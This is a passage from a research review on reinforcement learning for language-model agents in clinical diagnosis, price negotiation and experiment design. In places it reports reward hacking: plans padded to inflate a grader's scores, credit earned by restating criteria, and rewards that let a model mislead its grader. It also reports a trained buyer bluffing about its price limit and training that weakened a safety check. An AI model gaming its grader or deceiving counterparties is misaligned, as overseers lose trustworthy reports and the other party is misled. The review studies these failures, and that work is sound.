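In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) filled this gap with DiagGym, a model they trained on hospital records to generate a plausible result for any test. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, DiagAgent, to order tests in DiagGym. They rewarded DiagAgent for diagnosing correctly, choosing relevant tests and keeping the investigation short.

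The version with 14 billion weights reached 62.6% accuracy on cases from the same hospital database, about 11 percentage points ahead of the best competing system. It took 6.7 turns on average, while DeepSeek-V3 stopped after about 2.5. On cases from other sources, the 14-billion-weight version's lead was smaller, at 63.8% against 60.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

DiagAgent also diagnosed more accurately when it only had to interpret tests than when it had to choose them too. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the real test results from the reference investigation, its diagnosis was correct 87.9% of the time. That is 25 percentage points higher than when it chose its own tests, although the results of those tests were simulated rather than real.

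The best competing model got about half of the cases right without any practice in DiagGym, so language models can already succeed at this task. But DiagAgent started from a different model, so we can't tell from this result how much coverage DiagAgent had before training.

### What the demonstrations added

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of whole investigations could help reinforcement learning by supplying successes that the base model never produces, or it could only teach the required format. Measuring the base model's success rate before fine-tuning helps to tell which.

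| Test | Starting model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, MedR-Bench | 51% | 74% | not applied |
| Hsu and colleagues, harder rare-disease cases | 46% | 69% | not applied |
| TrustMed-RL, rare-disease cases | 16.3% | 24.7% | 37.1% |

Hsu and colleagues obtained their gains by supervised fine-tuning. They had two stronger models investigate 2,896 published cases and kept the parts of those investigations where the leading diagnosis moved closer to the right one and changed in response to test results. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on the resulting 32,681 examples, then outscored one of its teachers, which had 235 billion. Filtering may explain this, since the student mostly imitated the teachers' better work. Before training, the student solved about half of the cases, so the demonstrations improved a skill it partly had.

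In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used both stages to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The model can interview a patient, choose examinations and tests, consult specialists and search the medical literature. They first fine-tuned it on consultations generated by GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.8-max, then ran reinforcement learning for about 37,000 consultations.

Before either stage, the model diagnosed 16.3% of the cases correctly. Training used groups of nine attempts. If the model had a 16.3% chance of success on every case, about 80% of these groups would contain at least one correct diagnosis. The real share would be lower because some cases are much harder than others, but the model clearly had some coverage from the start.

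The demonstrations did more than teach format. About 93% of the base model's actions were already valid, but it stopped investigating early and obtained only 31% of the available test findings. That share rose to 57% after the demonstrations and 73% after reinforcement learning. A stricter success rate, which requires a correct diagnosis and at least half of the test findings, rose from 6.6% to 18.8% and then to 32.5%. The demonstrations seem to have made thorough investigations much more common, and reinforcement learning seems to have made them more common still. Zhan and colleagues started all their reinforcement learning runs from fine-tuned models, so their results cannot show whether reinforcement learning would have worked without the demonstrations.

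They also put some cases in a separate "unsolvable" group because the models they had tried failed on them, but the untrained eight-billion-parameter model solved 10.4% of these at least once in three evaluations, and the fully trained one solved 20.5%. Some of those successes depended on lenient matching of disease names. With exact matching, the figures were 2.1% and 7.5%.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found a better candidate for a setting where successful attempts are missing. They built three small artificial tasks, one of which is deciding whether to renew a prescription. In each task, a program knows the patient's hidden condition and can calculate the best sequence of questions. They gave the four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma twelve attempts at each case and counted an attempt as successful if its reward was close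 to that of the best sequence.

The untrained model succeeded at least once on 58% of all the prescription cases, but on none of the seven high-risk ones. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded at least once on all seven. It could already use the required format on other cases, so the demonstrations must have taught it something about handling the high-risk ones. The untrained model failed all 84 attempts on those cases, so its average success rate there was probably below 3.6%, but it may not have been zero. Reinforcement learning might still have found a few successes, but Murphy and Saenz did not try it from the untrained model on this task.

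Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also make a model fail at cases it could previously handle. In a second task, diagnosing chest and abdominal complaints, the researchers removed every high-risk case from the demonstrations. The fine-tuned model then never chose emergency treatment. Before fine-tuning, the model had handled one of two high-risk cases well at least once, so the fine-tuning probably suppressed that ability.

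When the researchers instead kept 30% of the high-risk demonstrations, the model succeeded at least once on all 14 high-risk test cases, though its typical attempt was still poor. Two forms of reinforcement learning raised its average reward on these cases, but the share of cases in which it ever succeeded fell from 100% to 14% with one and 36% with the other. The model had learned to avoid the worst outcomes but not to follow the best procedure. Training had successful attempts to reinforce, but other strategies earned reward more easily.

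### Rewarding the outcome or the questions

The artificial tasks also let Murphy and Saenz compare rewards precisely, because they could measure how far each trained model was from the best possible investigation. The reward is the score for the final decision, which depends on the hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question asked. For example, a decision that scores 0.90 after three questions gets a reward of 0.81.

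The researchers compared this outcome reward with a denser one that also rewards informative questions. The simulator's probabilities are known exactly, so a program can calculate how much each answer reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, about the patient's condition. If two conditions are equally likely and an answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. In the diagnostic task, the extra reward was 0.2 times this reduction, so the question would add about 0.07, more than the penalty for asking it. They used the extra reward only in training and scored every model on the outcome reward.

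| Diagnostic task | Average reward | Questions per case | Moderate-risk cases with a success in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome reward plus information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

The best possible policy asks about 3.9 questions on average. Trained with the outcome reward, the model earned a higher average reward but asked even fewer questions than before. Each question always lowers the reward, but it helps only when the answer changes the decision. For one high-risk patient, the best policy asked four questions and chose emergency treatment, earning a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, earning 0.17. Such failures barely affect the average when dangerous cases are rare.

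Information credit helped most on the 35 moderate-risk cases. The difference in average reward is less certain, because it comes from three training runs per method and their results overlap. The test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to show which reward was safer.

The size of the credit also matters. In the third task, choosing the dose of a blood-thinning drug, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33. Multiplying that reduction by 0.1 gave a credit of 0.033, just above the penalty for asking the question, and the model asked 2.7 questions per case, close to the ideal 2.8. With a multiplier of 0.03 it asked 1.2, and with 0.2 it asked 4.1. Even at the best setting, its average reward was slightly below the untrained model's. This task offered little to gain, since perfect questioning beat the best fixed decision by only 0.075.

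For real patients, nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate this credit. Zhan and colleagues used a cruder substitute based on the share of specialist reports on the patient's images that the model has obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earns 10% of its credit with no reports, 55% with a quarter and 100% with all. The model's investigations grew longer under this reward, whereas in the artificial tasks they shrank under the outcome reward. In both cases the model learned to investigate as much as the reward made worthwhile, which may differ from what a patient needs.

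### Whether the simulations reward good medicine

In these experiments, the harder problem was usually to reward the right behaviour rather than to find a first success.

In the ResidencyRL evaluation, clinicians judged 99 of 100 simulated telehealth consultations to be realistic. But real patients may still withhold different facts or reveal them in response to different questions. The model that played the patient in training was also the starting point for the doctor, so the two could share mistaken assumptions about how patients talk. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that text leaves out physical examination, tone of voice and facial expression, and that only studies with real patients can show whether the skills carry over.

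DiagGym receives the patient's final diagnosis before it generates any test results, so those results could point to the disease more clearly than real ones do. Physicians found 95 of 100 sampled cases medically consistent, but consistent results can still make the diagnosis too obvious. DiagAgent's training and full-investigation tests also used the same simulator, so the agent may have learned some of the simulator's quirks.

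A reference diagnosis can be wrong as well. In ResidencyRL, a language model writes each case and its reference diagnosis, and another model call checks that the two are consistent. Hospital records contain the doctors' conclusions. If the doctors were wrong, a model that identifies the real disease loses reward, and training pushes it toward their error. Published case reports may have more carefully confirmed diagnoses, but the reports may also be in the base model's pretraining data, which would inflate its success rate just as leaked mathematics problems do.

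Judging the choice of tests against the patient's record has a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues score DiagAgent's choices by their overlap with the reference investigation. The model therefore gains credit for an unnecessary blood test if the doctor ordered it, and loses credit for choosing a better test that the doctor overlooked. A reward based on this comparison would teach the model to copy local habits. Hsu and colleagues avoid inventing results by returning "unavailable" for any test missing from the published case, but this also favours the original doctor's choices, since no other test returns a result.

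Reinforcement learning can also weaken safeguards that the main score does not measure. Zhan and colleagues tested whether their model could detect when an image showed the wrong part of the body. It detected 73% of these mismatches after training on the demonstrations but only 53% after reinforcement learning, while its diagnostic accuracy rose by half.

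## Can reinforcement learning teach negotiation?

When two parties bargain over a price, a program can score the result without an expert or a second language model. The score is graded, so a buyer who saves a little money earns a little reward. Even a poor negotiator therefore gets a training signal, as long as its results vary. Most language models already close deals, so if the base model lacks anything, it is more likely to be the skill to get a good price than the ability to reach a deal.

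### How a price becomes a reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to buy products from another model. In one test case, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, and neither side knows the other's limit. If they agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

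(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

The denominator here is $32.76, the width of the bargaining range. The buyer's reward is 0 for paying the full $56, 0.18 for $50, 0.79 for $30, and 1 for $23.24. Ending without a deal also gives a reward of 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. Some products cost more than the budget, so any deal on them gives −1 and the buyer does best by walking away.

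Suppose seven of eight attempts end at $56 and one ends at $50. The average reward is 0.023, so the $50 deal has an advantage of +0.16 and each of the others has −0.02. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which raises the $50 deal's advantage to +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among eight attempts at a mathematics problem. The model can start to improve without having found the $30 deal. It also does not need an equally weak opponent, as a beginner in board-game self-play does.

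Before training, the model reached agreement in 73% of its test negotiations. If that rate applied to every product, about one in 40,000 groups of eight negotiations would contain no deal.

### What strong play looks like

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models bargained with each other 15,000 times. OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded faster than they did. It closed 96% of the negotiations in which both sides could gain, and kept 77% of the bargaining range in those deals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but had the smallest share (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%), so its concessions did not lead to more agreements.

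A language model can know what the other side wants and still negotiate poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave models information about their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The models represented those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, because they often made concessions without asking for something valuable in return. The opening offers largely determined the outcome. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models acting as sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

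### A buyer trained against one seller

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model with 30 billion weights, against a fixed copy of itself playing the seller. A program blocked any sale below cost. Each of the 60 training steps included eight negotiations over each of 64 products, for a total of about 31,000 negotiations. The researchers used no demonstrations.

At first the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower, and between steps 12 and 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. After step 30 it lowered them again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

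The reward helps to explain the deadlock. Winning 80% of the bargaining range but closing a deal only 30% of the time gives an average reward of 0.24, the same as always closing a deal for 24% of the range. The untrained model's share was 24%, so the buyer could lose many deals before its bolder offers reduced its average reward.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Share of range kept in those deals |
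|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (1 trillion weights) | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% |

The trained model's reward was nearly twice that of the best larger model. But the larger models had no practice at this task, while the trained one had bargained tens of thousands of times with the same seller used in the test. The comparison is good evidence that practice helps, but it doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that practice matters more than size.

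### Whether the buyer's tactics were new

Liu and colleagues describe the last phase as the emergence of new persuasive skills. To test whether a tactic is new, they would have to sample the base model many times and count how often the tactic already appears, as the pass@k comparisons did for mathematics. They sampled the base model only four times per test product and reported its average opening offer, not how often it opened very low. The base model might already open at a fifth of its budget once in a hundred attempts. A check that takes less compute would be to tell the base model to open that low and see how much of the gain from training it recovers.

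The evidence for persuasion is also thin. It comes from the stable deal rate, the length of the conversations and a published transcript of the cologne negotiation. The untrained buyer offered $50, then $56, and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, offered $25 and then $30, and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted, but it had already named $30 as its minimum in its first reply, so the buyer may have gained more from its low opening offer and the seller's disclosure than from anything it said later.

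The conversation lengths are also inconclusive. According to the main text, conversations got longer in the last phase, which would fit a buyer that slowly persuades the seller to lower the price. But according to the appendix, they settled at a shorter length when a good deal was possible.

### When demonstrations and reinforcement learning conflict

Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on negotiations DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then applied GRPO with GPT-4.1 as the opponent.

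The demonstrations taught the models to hold out for better terms. They kept 15 to 40 percentage points more of the bargaining range, but most versions closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97% of possible deals at the start, 49% after the demonstrations and 99% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the bargaining range was 39% at the start and 40% after reinforcement learning.

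Reinforcement learning favoured closing deals because the seller's average earnings depend on its closing rate multiplied by its share of the range. The untrained seller closed 97% of deals and took 39% of the range in each, so it earned about 38% per negotiation. After the demonstrations it closed 49% of deals, so even if its share had risen by the full 40 points, to 79%, it would have earned only 39%. Being more selective therefore brought little or no extra reward, and the seller could earn just as much by closing more deals at worse prices.

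Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives the model no credit for price whether it walks away or accepts a loss. This probably explains why the smaller model accepted losses more often after reinforcement learning when selling to o3-mini, another OpenAI model. When no mutually beneficial deal existed, it accepted a loss in 4% of these negotiations at first, 0.25% after the demonstrations and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

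The zero reward for walking away is a weaker explanation for why the models' share of ordinary deals fell. Liu and colleagues also gave a reward of 0 for walking away, yet their buyer's share more than tripled. Their reward for a completed deal depended only on where the price fell relative to the budget and the cost, whereas Bergemann and colleagues gave up to 1.5 of a possible 2.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers. The two experiments also used different models, opponents and KL penalties, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

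### Model size and learning rate

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price and a service plan. Each side has different, private values for the terms, so both can gain by trading a term they care little about for one they value. The seller's reward for a deal ranges from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and the reward for failing to agree is −0.3. Badly formatted or very long negotiations incur small penalties.

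The researchers tested every seller on the same 1,152 negotiations, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra as buyers. Neither buyer was used in training. The table gives average scores without the small penalties.

| Model size | Untrained | Shared learning rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion weights | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion weights | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
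| 12 billion weights | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion weights | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the shared learning rate, the gain rose from +0.001 for the smallest model, which is indistinguishable from zero, to +0.078 for the largest. At triple that rate, the smallest model gained 0.037 and the next smallest gained 0.089, the largest gain of the four models. The results at the shared rate therefore don't show that small models cannot learn to negotiate.

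The experiment cannot separate the effects of size and architecture. The two smaller models store extra information about each token in every layer, and the two larger ones have a conventional design. Google offers no conventional Gemma 4 model below 12 billion weights and none of the other kind above 4.5 billion. About half of the increase in gain occurs between 4.5 and 12 billion weights, where the design changes. The largest model also used 6 to 13 times as much training compute as the smallest, and the researchers trained each version only once.

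Tabacof and Joglekar suggest that larger models gain more because their base versions already cover more strategies, but they did not measure coverage. The smallest model's lack of progress at the shared learning rate seems to have a simpler cause, since training barely changed its weights. At the higher rate, its weights changed more and it made progress, so it must already have had some better negotiations to learn from.

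Training does seem to have amplified one behaviour, proposing specific terms in the opening message. The untrained 12-billion-weight seller did this in 2.4% of negotiations, so about 18% of groups of eight would contain at least one such opening. After training at triple the rate, it did this in 77%. But these openings may not have caused the higher scores, since the 4.5-billion-weight model gained the most and opened with specific terms in only 21% of negotiations.

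Before training, all four models already closed at least 94% of their deals. The 12-billion-weight model scored 0.525, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) when those models acted as sellers. After training, it scored higher than both.

### Unfamiliar opponents

A model that practises against one opponent may learn that opponent's weaknesses instead of how to negotiate. Liu and colleagues tested for this by replacing the seller used in training with GPT-5.4. Their trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.766 to 0.408, so some of its success probably depended on the familiar seller. Its reward was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 got as a buyer (0.182), though it closed 75% of deals and GPT-5.4 closed 91%.

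The researchers also instructed the original seller to refuse almost every offer. The untrained buyer reached a deal in only 0.8% of these negotiations, or about 4 in 512, and gained almost nothing from them. The trained buyer, which had practised only with the ordinary seller, reached a deal in 40%. As with short and long calculations, the model learned a skill where good results were common and then used it where they had been rare. Part of the improvement, though, was simply that the trained buyer almost never exceeded its budget, while the untrained buyer did so in 37% of these negotiations.

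Tabacof and Joglekar found that improvement against one buyer did not transfer to another. They trained the smallest Gemma model at ten times the shared learning rate, with only GPT models as buyers. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but did not improve against Claude Sonnet 5. When it failed to reach a deal, it had usually repeated its demands without conceding, and 92% of its messages contained stray formatting characters. Its average score over both buyers was the highest of any version of that model, so the average hid the lack of improvement against Claude. With only one buyer from each company, the experiment cannot show whether the model had adapted to GPT models in general or only suited this one.

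Transfer to a new subject was also uncertain. On used-car sales, which the researchers had left out of training, only two of the eight gains at the shared and triple rates were distinguishable from zero. That test used 128 negotiations per seller, too few to detect small improvements.

### What simulated counterparts leave out

In all three training studies, each negotiation is a single deal, and the other party remembers nothing afterwards. The trained cologne buyer claimed its limit was $30 when it could have paid $56. A real seller who discovered the bluff might charge more next time or refuse to deal. Suppose two buyers each have ten chances to deal with the same seller. One earns 0.8 by bluffing in the first deal and nothing from the other nine, while a fairer buyer earns 0.5 from each. The fairer buyer earns 5.0 in total, but a reward that scores each deal separately favours the bluff.

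The simulations also simplify the alternatives to a deal. For the Gemma sellers, failing to agree is worse than accepting the worst contract on offer, whereas a real business can often wait for another customer.

Much of what the Gemma sellers gained came at the buyer's expense. At the shared learning rate, the buyer's loss was about 90% of the seller's gain for the two bigger models, and the combined value to both sides did not measurably change. At triple that rate, the combined value rose and the buyer's loss was about half the seller's gain. The reward counted only the seller's side in both cases. A company that depends on repeat customers might want to reward the buyer's benefit too.

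People may also react differently from the models that stand in for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same bargaining game. The people made concessions out of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Their total gains could still look similar. A buyer that learns to make extreme opening offers to accommodating models could offend a person who would have accepted a reasonable one.

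*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) reports that untrained models' strategies often diverge from human preferences, and that prompting and fine-tuning based on those preferences improve their bargaining. This may make a model's behaviour more acceptable to people, but it cannot replace testing the model with people. A developer could also simulate repeated dealings by giving the seller a memory and rewarding the buyer for its total gains over many deals. The developer would then have to decide how long a deception affects the seller's later behaviour, and the buyer would learn to bluff as often as the seller tolerated.

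## Can reinforcement learning teach experiment design?

Researchers may need months to judge whether an experiment was informative, whereas a program can score a negotiated price as soon as the deal closes. The researchers have to run the experiment, analyse the results and check whether they rule out any of the explanations being considered. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of these judgments, so several research groups have instead rewarded models for plans that look good before anyone carries them out. A few have used the results of experiments as the reward.

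### What papers leave out

Published papers describe many finished experiments, but researchers rarely publish the designs they rejected, the pilot runs that failed or the practical reasons for their choices. A model that learns from papers may therefore write plausible plans but be poor at judging which ones would work. Its success rate is hard to measure because somebody would have to run the experiments.

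Even experiments that run entirely on computers can require a lot of computation. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose better ways to pretrain a small language model. Testing one batch of 128 ideas took 1,024 GPUs (the processors used to train AI) about 25 minutes, or 427 GPU-hours. At that rate, running one such experiment for each of the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have taken about 18 million GPU-hours. For medicine, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that accurate simulators are infeasible and that learning by trial and error in the real world raises ethical concerns.

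### How a rubric becomes a reward

FutureHouse could check many of ether0's chemistry answers with a program, but a research plan has no single right answer. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria like those teachers use to mark essays. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and label each criterion by importance. A second model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each one. A program then calculates

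reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake counts for 0.9. An ordinary pass/fail reward is the special case with only one criterion.

Suppose the task is to plan a test of whether a fertilizer increases tomato yields. The rubric has two essential criteria, an untreated comparison group and random assignment of plants. Having enough plants to detect the expected difference is important, and recording soil moisture is optional. The weights add up to 3.0. A group of four plans might score as follows:

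| Criteria met | Rubric reward | Advantage | Reward only for meeting all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Comparison group | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Comparison group, enough plants | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Comparison group, random assignment | 0.67 | +0.28 | 0 |

The pass/fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, while the rubric reinforces the two better plans. But none of the four plans records soil moisture, so the model can't learn that criterion from this group. The coverage condition still applies with a rubric, but to each criterion separately.

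Gunjal and colleagues tested their rewards on medical and scientific questions, not on experiment design. Models trained with the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. Criteria written for each question also worked better than a fixed list of general ones. When a science question has a known answer, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the correctness of that answer the dominant weight, so that a wrong answer cannot score well by meeting the other criteria. This check cannot be used for a research plan, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

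### Training on criteria from published studies

Goel and colleagues applied rubric rewards to research plans. One language model extracted a research goal, a reference solution and a list of criteria from each paper, and a second model selected the best set and cut the list to ten. One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others test for useful features that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

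The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model, but it had the criteria and the reference solution, which the model writing the plan did not. Checking whether a plan has a comparison group is easier than thinking of one, so a model can give useful grades to plans it could not have written. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty of 1 for plans over 750 words, because longer plans tend to meet more criteria and score higher with model judges.

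A smaller model, with 4 billion weights, shows why partial credit mattered. Before training, its plans met 12% of the criteria, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for grading during training. If the small model met each criterion independently at that rate, a plan would meet all ten about once in 1.6 billion attempts, so coverage would be zero for any realistic number of attempts. But all eight plans in a group would fail every criterion in only about one group in 28,000. After training with the 30-billion-weight grader, the small model met 29.7% of the criteria.

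Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the larger model's plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They found the trained model's plans sounder, but usually considered the untrained model's plans clearer and more feasible. The untrained model's high score suggests it could already plan fairly well. Goel and colleagues also say the training may only be "eliciting" abilities the model already had.

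The skill carried over to other fields. A copy trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. It also improved by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative fields, where it beat the copy trained on such preprints. Training probably taught general habits, such as being specific and justifying each step. However, these scores come from a panel of three language models. On the machine-learning plans, the panel's majority vote agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's κ = 0.297, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

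### When the question gives away the criteria

If a research goal asks for full automation and a criterion checks for it, a model can earn credit by repeating the request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether it could infer each criterion from the question alone. It could do so for 31.3% of the criteria in the machine-learning set by Goel and colleagues and 34.1% in their preprint set. The lowest figure among the earlier datasets was 11.9%.

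PaperGym reduces leakage by using different parts of a paper for the question and the answer. A model writes the question from the research goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then proposes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer together. PaperGym merges the two lists and keeps the ten criteria that matter most, judged against the reference answer. The leakage rate is 3.7%, but the same model wrote the criteria and measured the leakage.

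Some leaked criteria are reasonable, because a plan should meet the requirements in the question. Less leakage is not always better, since a criterion that nobody could infer from the question may just require the method that the paper's researchers happened to choose.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 10,000 computer-science papers in two stages. In the first, self-distillation, two copies of the model receive the same partly written plan, but only one also receives the criteria. Training moves the uninformed copy's next-token probabilities toward the informed copy's. The second stage is GRPO with a rubric reward. The table gives scores out of 100 on a test of experimental design.

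| Model size | Untrained | Self-distillation only | GRPO only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 8.6 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion weights | 13.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 8 billion weights | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

GRPO alone had no measurable effect on the smallest model. Self-distillation may have helped because the informed copy can favour steps that the model rarely includes in its own plans, whereas GRPO can reinforce only steps those plans already contain. The two-stage models also received more training, but when every method had 400 training steps on another benchmark, the smallest model still did best with both stages. The two stages together raised the average score on five benchmarks by 5.6, 5.0 and 4.8 points for the three model sizes. The scores remain low, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.6 on the design test without this training.

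### Whether a higher-scoring plan is a better experiment

Neither research group carried out the plans, so the evidence that the plans would lead to better experiments is indirect. In 73% of cases, the experts who compared the plans predicted better outcomes from the trained model's plan. Si and colleagues describe earlier studies in which ideas from language models looked convincing to reviewers but proved ineffective when human researchers tried them.

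Training can also teach the model to exploit the grader's weaknesses. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the grader's scores kept rising after about 120 steps, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4 no longer kept up. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores, and the researchers went back to the version from step 100. The grader also rated the plans as becoming more cost-effective, while Claude rated them as becoming less so.

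The reference solutions, which were summaries of completed studies, met only 24.1% of their own criteria, fewer than the trained 4-billion-weight model's plans did. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details. The small model had learned to write down more of what the criteria ask for, not to design better studies than the published ones.

When a rubric is based on a published paper, even a perfect grader may take credit away from a better design because it differs from the paper's. The same problem arises when a model's choice of medical tests is scored against the doctor's. Such rubrics can teach a model to plan as competently as published researchers do, but they reward it little for finding a design that those researchers missed.

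### Rewarding results from real experiments

Si and colleagues rewarded experiment ideas directly for their results. In one of their two tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed changes to a GRPO program that trains a small model in mathematics. A second language model wrote the code for each idea, and the reward was the small model's accuracy after training, or 0 if the code failed to run. Each batch had 256 ideas.

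The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. At least a quarter of the ideas must have run to produce an average of 0.253, so zero coverage was not the obstacle. But the best result in each batch showed no clear improvement, and the average was still below the original program's 0.480.

In the pretraining task, the model converged on two simple ideas, replacing one standard component with another and averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. GRPO favours safe changes like these because they earn more reward on average. A change that always runs and gives 48% accuracy earns an average of 0.48, while a more ambitious one that reaches 70% but runs only one time in five earns 0.14. A researcher, however, needs the ambitious change to work only once.

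Evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly revises the best ideas so far without changing its weights, did find better methods. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposing the ideas, it raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution by students on a Stanford course (68.8%). Claude is a stronger model than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so this result does not show that search works better than reinforcement learning.

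To avoid running every experiment, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has a frozen language model predict each proposal's gain from records of earlier experiments, and uses the predicted gain as the reward. This takes much less compute, but it again lets the model being trained earn reward by misleading a grader.

No published study appears to have trained a language model on rewards from live laboratory experiments. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) addresses a related problem, choosing which genes to test next in CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find those that affect a given outcome. Language models made better choices when they could see earlier results, but a policy trained specifically to adapt to such results did better still.

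### Practising in simulated laboratories

A simulator can return results immediately and check the conclusion against the truth, which its designer knows. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated replication studies. The model receives a claim about a treatment, the original data and a budget. It must analyse the data, decide whether they support the claim, choose the size of a new experiment, run it and reach a final decision. The reward is 1 if every step follows the laboratory's stated rules and 0 otherwise.

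Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in 22.1% of attempts on 30 cases kept out of training. If that rate applied to every case, 86% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. After 3,072 training attempts, its success rate on the 30 cases was 72.1%. This result came from a single training run. The skill was also narrow, as success on a second kind of simulated study, comparing two measuring methods, improved only when training included it. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the score rose from 0.501 to 0.605, but only because the model finished more of its answers in the required format. Its accuracy stayed the same on questions it answered both before and after training.

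The replication task also leaves little room for design, since the brief largely fixes the procedure. Lorup trained the same model on 12 kinds of puzzle that require experiments, repeatedly fine-tuning it on successful attempts, mostly its own. The model was tested on those 12 kinds and three others. Its success rate rose on all ten kinds that it had sometimes solved before training, partly because it made fewer formatting errors. It gained at most one success on each of the five kinds it had never solved.

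One of those five was rule induction, in which the model must discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Choosing the right experiments is crucial to solving these puzzles. Even with perfect analysis, a fixed series of experiments solved only 2% to 28% of them, compared with at least 98% of another kind of puzzle. By the end of training, the model solved three-quarters of the easiest rule-induction puzzles but none at the standard levels, so practice on easy versions did not teach it to solve the harder ones.

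*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) also finds that choosing experiments is harder for language models than interpreting them. The models had to work out which variables in a simulated system affect which others. Their success rate rose from 17% to 78% when they were given 125 times the resources for experiments.

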